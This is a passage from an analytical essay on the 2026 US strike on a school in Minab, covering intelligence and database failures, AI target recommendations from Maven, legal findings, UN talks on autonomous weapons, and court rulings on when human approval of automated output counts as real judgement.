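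On 18 March, Albergotti reported in Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human error in intelligence work. They said that the base would have been a deliberate target, on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers could examine. According to them, analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and if something had seemed odd, they would normally have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images in detail.

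On this account, a reviewer could have caught the mistake with a recent image or an internet search, since the school appeared in a list of Iranian businesses. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. That may be true of software that compares images, but under the procedure his sources described, people used the software only after they became suspicious, so reviewers who saw nothing wrong would not have used it. His sources were also mostly describing how such reviews usually work, which is weaker evidence of how this target was reviewed.

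A more damaging claim appeared in July. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in a database that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, but it appears to have taken the claim from CNN. If the claim is right, the warning alone gave a reviewer enough reason to stop, ask questions and order a new image. It would also be an odd case of automation bias, since the commanders would have disregarded a machine's warning about its own data.

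In September Bloomberg published the fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry, citing officials familiar with its findings. They described a chain of failures, which Chennamkulath lists as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, told a conference in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have decided without checking anything.

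The March and September accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Analysts could have put the building on a list years ago, and Maven could have picked it from that list and recommended it for the first day. Both sets of sources would then be right. Maven could also have put the site forward by itself, after combining the old entry with other data about the base. The word "recommended" covers either case. Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select targets independently, which is compatible with both cases if "select" means making the final decision.

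"Heavy reliance" is just as vague. It might mean that staff trusted Maven's recommendation and skipped a check they would otherwise have made, or only that they used Maven for every step, as they did for other targets. Only the first would be evidence that the software made reviewers less careful. Nobody has published who approved the target, what was on that person's screen or how long they looked at it.

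It is also unclear whether anyone asked the intelligence agencies for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this vetting for the opening strikes of a campaign. If the agencies did vet the building, at least one more group of people failed to find the analyst's note. If they didn't, a commander either decided that a file this old didn't need vetting or never learned how old it was.

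### Two people and one record

Suppose that Maven recommended the building and a reviewer then opened its file. The file described a naval facility, and its coordinates matched the building, which stood beside a real base. The reviewer could have spent an hour confirming these details and then approved the target in good faith.

Approval adds very little in such a case, because the reviewer checks the proposal against the same record that produced it. This would also be true if an analyst had proposed the building. The analyst could explain the reasoning, but that would not help if it rested on an entry that nobody had corrected since the school opened.

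The size of the problem depends on how many errors come from the shared database. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are false, 15 because the database is out of date and 5 for other reasons, such as a mistyped coordinate. Reviewers who consult only the database might catch 4 of those 5 but would catch none of the 15, so 16 would get through. A second group of equally careful reviewers using the same database would reduce that to about 15. But if the first group also had current images that revealed 10 of the 15 outdated entries, only 6 false targets would get through.

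In Minab the useful information existed, and some of it was easy to get:

| What a reviewer could have consulted | What it would probably have shown |
|---|---|
| The database entry | A naval facility |
| Maven's recommendation | A military target, if Maven relied on that entry |
| The seven-year-old image | Possibly the dividing walls |
| A current satellite image | Walls, separate entrances and a playground |
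| The analyst's note from 2019 | That the building's use had changed |
| Iranian business listings | A school |

Checking the first two sources would only have repeated the mistake. The analyst's note would have corrected it fastest, but a reviewer had to know that the note existed and have access to the tool that held it. To use the current image and the listings, a reviewer needed only the habit of checking them. The image wouldn't have ruled out weapons in the building, since an army might sometimes use a school as a depot. But a playground behind its own wall is ample reason for doubt, and the Protocol's presumption of civilian use expressly covers schools.

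Nothing reported about the naval building suggests that it was an urgent target, unlike a launcher about to fire, which a reviewer has only minutes to check. This weakens the obvious defence that there was no time, since US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Spending half an hour on a recent image and a web search for each target would have taken about 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 of the thousands of people who work on target lists. Getting a thousand recent images takes longer than looking at them, but most of these buildings had been on file for years, and Washington had some control over when the war began.

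Knowing about the school would also have affected the rest of the attack. The base next door was still a military objective, so planners could have taken the school off the list and struck the other buildings. They would have had to consider the danger to several hundred children from a dozen explosions nearby, and might have chosen a smaller weapon or waited until the school was empty. A reviewer who asks only whether a target is military would overlook these options.

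### What the lawyers have concluded

The most serious finding so far comes from the UN mission, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022. Its report of 14 September 2026 (A/HRC/63/61) found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States committed war crimes, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). (The report also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters.) For Minab, the mission named the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It wrote to Washington three times and received no answer, Shalev reports.

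Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarises the mission's finding that the US strike on the school was an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target. The mission objected to a second US strike that day, which killed 22 people at a sports complex in the city of Lamerd, because the weapon scattered metal pellets over a wide area. It called the harm disproportionate. A reviewer could have foreseen that danger from the choice of weapon, without knowing anything more about the target.

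Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case that the strikes were war crimes. For Minab, both parts of the finding need more argument than a summary can give. An attack is normally indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective, as when an attacker shells a whole district. Here planners chose a specific building and apparently believed it was military. To call the attack indiscriminate, the mission has to show that firing at a building without properly checking it is legally similar to firing without a military target. That position is reasonable, because otherwise an attacker could escape the rule by trusting an old file. But the mission still has to explain why this mistake was more than a breach of the duty to take precautions.

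Recklessness would also be hard to establish, because it requires that someone saw the risk. The analyst who found the school had no part in approving the strike, as far as is known, and whoever approved it may never have heard of the school. Their combined knowledge doesn't make either of them reckless. Someone in the chain would have to have known that the file might well be wrong and gone ahead anyway.

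This is why the reported warnings about outdated intelligence matter. A commander who dismissed them knew of the risk, even without knowing about the school. Evidence that senior officers knew in general that the database was out of date would also help, but less, because it wouldn't show that they doubted the information about this building. If the warnings never reached the people who approved the strike, those people were more likely negligent. Even with proof of the warnings, a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would probably fail, because the court applies a stricter test of intent and knowledge.

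Amnesty International reached a narrower conclusion in March, that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions. The evidence for this is much stronger, because the military had a note about the building in one of its own tools, and a current image would have raised the same doubts. A defender could answer that commanders are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them, and that nobody can search every system before every strike. That might excuse a particular officer, but it is a poor excuse for the state, which decided how its databases would work and had known for years that they were out of date.

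Other lawyers have also begun by asking what the law required of the attack. In *When Intelligence Fails*, a late-March legal analysis of the targeting, Orenstein (2026) treats the strike as an intelligence failure and argues that the law of armed conflict demands that people learn from it and reform. Much more evidence was public by 17 November, when Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) began publishing their two-part analysis, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*. The first part examines whether that evidence establishes a violation of the law of armed conflict.

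None of these analyses includes the Pentagon's findings. Further legal argument would probably settle less than learning from the inquiry whether the person who approved the strike saw how old the information was, and whether anybody asked for a new image. The first question bears mainly on individual guilt, and the second on whether the United States did everything feasible.

### What Central Command changed

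Central Command responded partly by using more AI. With Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, it made dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more open-source information about civilian activity near targets, and Central Command has strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

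Some of this would probably have helped in Minab. A program that compared the entry with public maps might have flagged the school in seconds, and it could have checked every target on the list the same way, whether or not a reviewer was suspicious. The benefit comes mainly from the added information. A program that analysed only the old entry, however well, would reach the same wrong answer and give the reviewer one more reason to believe it.

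Maven still can't correct the military's main database by itself. If it flags a building as a school, someone has to change the official entry, or the next planner who uses that database outside Maven may again find the building listed as a naval facility. The 2019 note failed in much the same way, because the right information was in one system while the wrong information stayed in the one that mattered. There is good reason to keep a person in charge of corrections, because software that could rewrite the database might also mislabel a school as a barracks, but the Pentagon then needs enough people to make the corrections.

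The new checks could also make reviewers less careful about targets that Maven doesn't flag, as happened to the students in the flight experiments when their computer aid gave no alert. A reviewer who knows that Maven checks for schools may assume that an unflagged building isn't a school, even if the software had no recent image of it. That risk would be smaller if the screen showed which sources Maven had checked and how old each was.

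Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, puts less of the blame on technology. According to The Decoder, he told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a profession that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Better flags won't help much if few of the people receiving them know how to investigate a building.

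### Fewer people to look for civilians

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent mistakes like this one. In 2022 it adopted a strategy for reducing civilian harm that called for planners to map civilians' locations in real time and to analyse the risks to them in more depth before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year.

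The cuts reached the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was working on the military's no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who had led the center's assessments of civilian harm, told the AP that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's reductions stopped the work on the lists. Bryant said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date. A former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the staff cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality".

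That goes beyond the evidence. The analyst's note was three years old when Congress told the Pentagon to create the office, and the entry stayed wrong while the office was fully staffed. Bryant and his colleagues had the whole world's schools and hospitals to check, and might not have reached Minab by February 2026. But they were looking for protected buildings without waiting for anyone to propose an attack. Their list could have given a reviewer a source separate from the target database, but after the cuts the office was no longer updating the list.

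## Proposed international rules on machine-made target recommendations

The most advanced international talks on AI in weapons concern autonomous weapons, which attack without anyone approving the particular target. The strike on the school in Minab falls outside these talks if a person made the final decision, as David Petraeus believes. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

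In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let states work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft with them for more than two years, and they adopted a final version on 4 September 2026.

### What the Geneva definition covers

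The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Because "and" joins the three verbs, a system has to do all three by itself to qualify. A missile that searches a wood for any rocket launcher still qualifies, even though a person chose the type of target.

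Hours before the group adopted the final version, the chair put on record how members understood the revised definition, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Members understood it to depend on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its designers' intent. But a system falls outside the definition when the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation.

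The program that proposes the bakery to a headquarters as a target is outside the definition because it isn't combined with a weapon and because no attack follows unless a reviewer accepts the proposal. If an army connected the program to a rocket launcher, the first reason would no longer apply, but the reviewer would still be deciding on one particular building. The definition doesn't distinguish a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a proposal from one who investigates it for a day.

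Someone could argue that a reviewer who knows nothing about the bakery hasn't "determined" anything. The chair's explanation gives this some support, because it describes a specific group as one that personnel "have themselves determined". If software listed forty houses and a reviewer accepted them all with one click, it would be odd to say the reviewer had determined the group. Some states would resist this reading, and it could bring a system inside the definition only if the list went straight to a weapon.

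Delegates had debated the exclusion at length three days earlier, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair's draft would then have required personnel to determine the moment of the attack as well as the target. China objected that weapons that go off only when something triggers them have existed since the First World War, so the change would cover many that aren't autonomous. Israel thought the only question was who determines the target. Once personnel have done so, its delegate said, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". Britain wanted the text to refer to the circumstances of the attack, and the United States wanted it to refer to the timing. None of these suggestions concerned how much the person knew about the target.

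Norway read the exclusion narrowly, as covering one vehicle with a known licence plate or one convoy on one road, but not three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield. On that reading, a system that attacked forty scattered houses by itself might count as an autonomous weapon even if a reviewer had already accepted the list. The chair's later explanation did not include Norway's limit.

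A launcher with both a manual and an automatic mode, like the Patriot, is harder to classify. It can choose targets by itself, but it may fall outside the definition when an operator determines each target.

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari points to another possible loophole in the definition. Because it lists three separate verbs, a token human contribution to one of those actions could take a weapon outside it. The group removed "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. Sari would remove it again and treat identification as part of selection, but would keep the exclusion for specific targets, because the duty to verify also applies to the specific target. That is a sensible boundary for autonomous weapons, but it still leaves it to existing law to deal with a reviewer who accepts a target without verifying it.

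### Human judgement and control

The December draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep autonomous weapons within the law. To achieve this, it says, states should have a human assess the legal obligations. They should also limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure someone can deactivate the weapon in time. The draft also calls for understandable interfaces, training, and measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

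Several of these measures would suit a targeting headquarters, but they apply only to autonomous weapons. The paragraph on automation bias could help an operator who supervises such a weapon. It wouldn't cover reviewers who accept or reject the software's proposals all day, although they have more opportunities to defer to a machine.

According to Sari, delegations have repeatedly complained that the phrase about judgement and control is vague. Sari would rather leave it undefined than adopt a poor definition. In the final week, a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that can't comply with the law was also removed from the text. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

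Turkey joined the consensus on the wording for autonomous weapons, but its delegate stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control over a weapon.

### What states agreed in November 2026

By September, more than 70 states supported using the text from the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seven states, including Brazil and Austria, proposed that the convention's review conference launch negotiations in November.

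The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker decision. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but didn't commit to binding rules (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Reuters, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, The News International, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

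States left open whether the rules will be binding. Even a binding treaty would not cover software that only recommends targets if states kept the September definition. Such a treaty might also give armies a reason to add a nominal approval step to an autonomous weapon, since having a person accept each target would exempt the weapon from the new restrictions. The added step would be an improvement only if that person could catch mistakes.

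### The General Assembly's separate process

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, on AI in the military domain and its implications for peace and security. That subject is broad enough to include target recommendations, as well as logistics, training and much else. The Assembly decides by vote, so a single state can't block a resolution as it can in Geneva, but Assembly resolutions on such matters don't bind states.

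Under the resolution, the UN held informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to participants other than governments. Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing for them, setting aside autonomous weapons to focus on software that supports decisions to use force. It asked states to set an agenda for the most serious uses instead of discussing military AI as a whole. It is unclear whether the exchanges led to any proposal on target recommendations.

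Governments have issued several non-binding declarations since 2023, including some from a series of summits on responsible military AI. Human Rights Watch objects that the declarations' abstract language of "responsibility" can obscure duties that states already have under international law.

### A halt on target recommendations

The British organisation Article 36, named after the Protocol's article on reviewing new weapons, goes further than either UN process. Its *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, published before the November conference, calls on states to stop using AI-driven systems "as a basis for target recommendations" until there are international rules. Under the proposed rules, such systems could not be "the primary basis for life and death decisions", people would have a right to keep their personal data out of the systems, and states would have to disclose which targeting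 functions they use and any harm these cause.

Article 36 is concerned with systems that "generate, identify or recommend" targets, which seems to include Maven when it marks a launcher in drone video. The temporary halt is stricter than the permanent rule. During the halt, a reviewer could not accept the bakery as a target on the program's recommendation. Under the permanent rule, the reviewer probably could if the decision rested mainly on other evidence, such as a surveillance team's report of crates going in at night.

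The rule on personal data would be hard to meet with Lavender, which reportedly scores most of Gaza's residents. It is hard to see how someone in a war zone could ask an enemy army to exclude their phone records. Article 36 would also require companies to protect the right to have personal data excluded, which might be more practical where a company handles the data first.

### Human Rights Watch's conditions

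In a briefing, Human Rights Watch joins Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using AI "as the basis for targeting decisions". This may prohibit less than Article 36's proposed halt. If a program suggests the bakery and an analyst then independently establishes that it holds ammunition, the decision arguably rests on the analyst's work, although the recommendation came from AI. Neither organisation defines "basis", so an army could continue much as before.

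The moratorium would last until states had met several conditions:

- the systems don't use unreliable data or data gathered in violation of people's rights;
- people keep meaningful control, with a speed and scale "within the cognitive capacities of users";
- people make informed, deliberate decisions, so that approval doesn't become automatic in practice;
- the systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and states are open about their use.

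The condition on speed and scale addresses the reviewer's problem most directly, but it specifies no figure, and an army could meet it by adding reviewers without reducing the number of attacks.

Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. If commanders choose a method that leaves reviewers 20 seconds, they can't cite the lack of time as proof that a longer check was impossible. The argument is weaker when the enemy causes the time pressure, as when a launcher is about to fire.

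### What the Red Cross would require

The ICRC's proposed treaty rules cover autonomous weapons. They would ban unpredictable ones and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) explains that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what they will strike, or when and where. A reviewer who approves a building as a target knows which building it is, so that objection doesn't apply to recommendations.

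The ICRC's broader legal view does apply to machine-made target recommendations. The ICRC holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful, so a reviewer could accept a program's proposal but could not leave the legal question to the program. According to Sari, the ICRC also insists that attackers keep gathering and analysing information until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. It endorses the view that classifying objects as military in advance would "negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target". Under that standard, nobody could have accepted the building in Minab as a target merely because an old entry described it as a naval facility.

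### The case for existing law

Russia took the opposing view at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that the law of armed conflict fully applies to weapons that use AI and that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions. Russia considers human control important but thinks each state should decide what form it takes. Turkey likewise said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The United States also argues that existing law is enough, according to bdnews24 (2026).

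These statements concern autonomous weapons. A government that thinks existing law is enough for a missile that picks its own targets is unlikely to want new rules for software that proposes targets for a person to approve.

They have a point, because the duty to verify already applies to every proposal. But states disagree about how much certainty it requires. It also doesn't specify how many proposals armies should give a reviewer or require them to publish how many their reviewers reject. Austria warned at the same meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. New rules could help most by making the existing duty specific enough for outsiders to see whether an army has met it.

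### Whether a ban would endanger civilians

A second argument against a halt is that it could take away tools that protect civilians. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, and supporters of targeting software similarly argue that more precise identification could do so. Article 36 replies that armies have so far used such systems to attack more targets with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits shouldn't outweigh the harm to civilians in actual wars.

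In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper from the think tank cep, Küsters and Conradie (2026) accept that better precision could in theory reduce casualties, but they find no evidence that it is doing so. They argue that precision does little good if reviewers have too many targets to have time to catch mistakes. They blame the way armies organise oversight more than the software, which weakens the case for a permanent ban. They also warn that restraint by Western armies alone would disadvantage those armies without bringing the humanitarian benefits, unless other countries made verifiable commitments. A halt on machine-made recommendations would be especially hard to verify, because a target list looks much the same whether an analyst or a program wrote it.

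The argument that software protects people is strongest for software that looks for civilians. A halt that switched off all of Maven would also remove its new checks for schools and other civilian buildings. States could avoid this by banning software from recommending targets but allowing it to flag reasons not to attack. The loss of protection would be harder to avoid with a program that finds launchers before they fire. The protective benefit is much harder to see in software that produces thousands of family homes as targets.

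The disclosure that Article 36 and Human Rights Watch want could help settle this, so it would be useful even to governments that reject a halt.

### Accepting a target that software found

| Text or proposal | Could a person accept the target? | On what conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva text | Yes, because it doesn't cover software that only recommends | Only those in existing law |
| Article 36 | Not during the halt, but probably afterwards | AI is not the primary basis, people can withhold their data, and states disclose how they use the system |
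| Human Rights Watch | Not during the moratorium if AI is the basis of the decision, but possibly afterwards | Reliable data, a manageable pace, an informed decision and a system that people can examine |
| ICRC's legal view | Yes | A person judges the attack's lawfulness, using information kept up to date |
| Russia and Turkey | Yes | Existing law, with Russia leaving the form of human control to each state |

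None of the proposals would permanently require a person to find every target. They differ mainly on whether armies must stop using the software while states write the rules, and on how much a reviewer must know before accepting a target it recommends.

The US House bill of July 2026 resembles Article 36's permanent rule in that it would require a source other than AI to verify an AI-generated target. But in Minab, a commander could have met that requirement by consulting the outdated target database, which is not AI. Such a rule would have to require a source that is current and independent of the proposal, whether or not that source uses AI.

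## Testing whether an approval is a judgement

Civilian courts have had to decide when a person's sign-off on a computer's output counts as a human decision. Their cases concern loans and jobs, and the European rules they applied don't govern warfare. The EU's AI Act exempts systems exclusively for military use, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't cover national security. The courts' reasoning is still useful because the judges had to ask what the person had contributed.

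### Credit scores and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The obvious way to avoid these duties is to have someone confirm the software's output.

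The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender had refused the applicant a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

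The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. On those facts, the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise companies could get round Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another apply it. The applicant would also have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank generally wouldn't have had the information. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), the finding about the banks' behaviour made the score a decision. The same score might be only advice to a bank that often lends to people with low scores after looking at their income.

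A targeting headquarters can divide its work in a similar way. If reviewers accept nearly every man whose score passes a threshold, as Abraham's sources said they did with Lavender, whoever sets the threshold decides most cases. Like the bank, the reviewer may be unable to explain the score. SCHUFA's method also assumes that people who share characteristics with a group will behave as the group did, which is close to how Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender works. Unlike a rejected borrower, who can go to court and demand reasons, the people in a house proposed as a target don't know that there is a score.

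### The Uber drivers

In a Dutch case, Uber permanently closed the accounts of four drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that two members of its risk team took the final step in each case. Its internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's information. The IDF describes its review of targets in similar terms.

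The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's claim that a specialised team had investigated and that two employees had to agree before closing an account (De Clercq, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*). In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers, holding that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*).

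The appeal judges had several reasons. Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and its messages to those three drivers didn't specify what they had done wrong. The team, based in Kraków, hadn't given the drivers a chance to respond. Uber also hadn't made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement by the group that brought the case. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which staff contacted a driver before deciding.

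The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview with the driver before closing the account. The court thought this made it plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview can give staff information that the software doesn't have. A reviewer can't interview the owner of a bakery in enemy territory, so the nearest equivalent is a new observation of the building.

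The two courts heard about the same procedure and reached opposite conclusions, mainly because the appeal judges wanted evidence that Uber's staff had followed it. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its principles. An army rarely has to give outsiders similar proof, which is one reason the IDF's account of its procedures and the officers' account of their practice remain hard to reconcile.

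Uber's later dispute with the Dutch data protection authority is about whether any human took part in the decisions. In August 2026 the authority fined the company about €825 million for suspending and deactivating drivers automatically, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The authority found that no human had intervened. Uber replied that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to the Reuters report in Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*. Good records of who decided each case could have settled much of the dispute.

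People who take part in a decision may do no more than read a score. An Australian workplace tribunal ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a delivery rider because the company's employees had ignored the rider's side of the story and focused on a customer rating that had fallen below 85%. The tribunal called this "illogical and arbitrary", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system*.

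### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the law classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

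Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest requirement, since someone can know about the bias and still defer to the machine. The duty falls mainly on the company that supplies the system, although the bias arises among the customer's staff, who work under deadlines and managers. It would be hard to prove that a particular overseer had been biased, because often nobody knows what the right decision was.

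The European Commission's *Article 14* is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the law's preamble gives the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason. EU or national law can waive the rule for police and border work where it would be disproportionate. Even with that exception, the rule requires more than the check that Abraham's sources described for junior targets in Gaza, where one officer listened for a man's voice.

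### Six conditions for a real approval

European guidelines on Article 22 deal directly with recommendations. If software in effect recommends a decision, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account, the decision is not solely automated, as Zwenne (2022) quotes them. The reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the outcome, according to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. These guidelines, the court rulings and Article 14 suggest six conditions that a reviewer's approval of a target should meet:

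| Condition | Where the civilian rules point to it | What it means for a proposed building |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence beyond the score | The guidelines' "other factors" | The reviewer can see the images, tracks and messages behind the label |
| A source independent of the proposal | The fourth driver's interview | The reviewer consults something the program did not use, such as a new image |
| Enough time | No figure, but nobody can weigh other factors without it | The reviewer can read the file and wait for new information |
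| Competence | The Uber ruling and Article 14 | The reviewer knows the law, the area and the program's usual errors |
| Power to refuse without penalty | The guidelines and the right to override in Article 14 | A refusal stops the attack and doesn't count against the reviewer |
| A recorded reason | Uber's failure to show what its staff did | The reviewer writes down why the building is a military objective |

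Some of these go further than the civilian rules. None of the rules mentions penalties, for instance, but formal authority to refuse is of little use if superiors shout at reviewers for more targets, as one of Abraham's sources described. Article 22 doesn't expressly require an independent source either. The Minab strike is the best argument for including it, because more time with the old file would not have revealed the school.

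Few commanders who sign a list of forty targets could meet all six conditions for each one. They don't have to if someone earlier in the chain has met them and can answer questions about the case. An urgent threat, such as a launcher about to fire, may leave no time to consult an independent source. For a building that has been on file for years, an army should need a good reason to skip any of the conditions.

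### From checklists to experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on the AI Act, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how well oversight works. A checklist might cover whether reviewers have protocols, training and a button for rejecting proposals. Uber would probably have met many of these requirements, since it had protocols, a specialised team and a rule that two people must agree. An experiment would measure how many wrong proposals the reviewers stop.

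Armies can do both, and they can also change the review to make a real judgement more likely. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from medicine and psychology laboratories. It helps show which procedures are worth trying, but not how much they would improve decisions in a targeting headquarters.

### Judging before seeing the proposal

A reviewer could study the images and reports on a building and record a provisional view before the screen shows the label "ammunition store" and the score. The experiments with radiologists and meal ingredients support this order. Answering first took the radiologists no extra time, but it made them reject some good advice, so an army that did this would probably fail to attack some real targets, or at least attack them later.

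Even if staff hide the label, reviewers know that the program flagged every building in the queue. Staff could make this clue less useful by mixing in buildings that the program didn't flag. Adding 250 ordinary buildings to 1,000 proposals would make one item in five ordinary and give reviewers a quarter more work. The system would have to block the added buildings from ever reaching the people who order attacks.

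### A second reviewer who can't see the first answer

A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already accepted a target may assume that the colleague checked it, much as the officers on the *Vincennes* relied on one another. Hiding the colleague's decision from the second reviewer prevents this.

The evidence for hiding it is indirect. In the flight experiments, two people working together made as many errors as one person alone, but the researchers didn't test pairs who worked separately. Article 14's rule on separate verification rests on the same idea but doesn't prove that it works.

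The benefit of a second reviewer depends heavily on time and on how independent the two reviews are. Suppose one reviewer catches 75% of false proposals. If a second reviewer independently catches 75% as well, and either can reject a proposal, only about 6% of false proposals get past both. But if the army adds no staff, each reviewer has half as long for each proposal. If the rush reduces each one's catch rate to 50%, the pair would catch 75%, the same as one unhurried reviewer. They might also reject more real targets, because either of them can say no.

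One outdated record can mislead both reviewers, so the second should start from a different source where possible, such as current imagery if the first reads the file. An army could also limit double review to the most dangerous cases. If 300 of 1,000 proposals were family homes or buildings near schools, reviewing only those twice would add 30% to the work instead of doubling it.

### Showing how old the data are and where they came from

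The screen could show the date and origin of each piece of evidence, and present everything from one handset as a single source. In the example of the fighter who gave his phone to his brother, the reviewer would at least see that the whole case depends on who is carrying the phone.

The date shown in a target's entry has to be the date of the observation. Staff reportedly reviewed the entry for the Minab school several times without correcting it, so a line reading "last reviewed" could have made very old information look recent. A line reading "use of building last confirmed" would have been more useful, if someone had recorded that date.

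Displaying the date when someone observed each fact is easy, but old databases may not record it. Staff would then have to go back through thousands of files to find it. Taking new images also ties up satellites and drones that commanders want for other work.

The case for this procedure comes mainly from the reporting on Minab, since none of the experiments tested showing dates on a screen. Some of the students and pilots overlooked accurate instruments, which is a reason not to rely only on displaying the dates. A stricter version would stop reviewers from accepting a building as a target until they had a current image. Exceptions for urgent threats would need a named officer's approval.

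### Limits on proposals per hour

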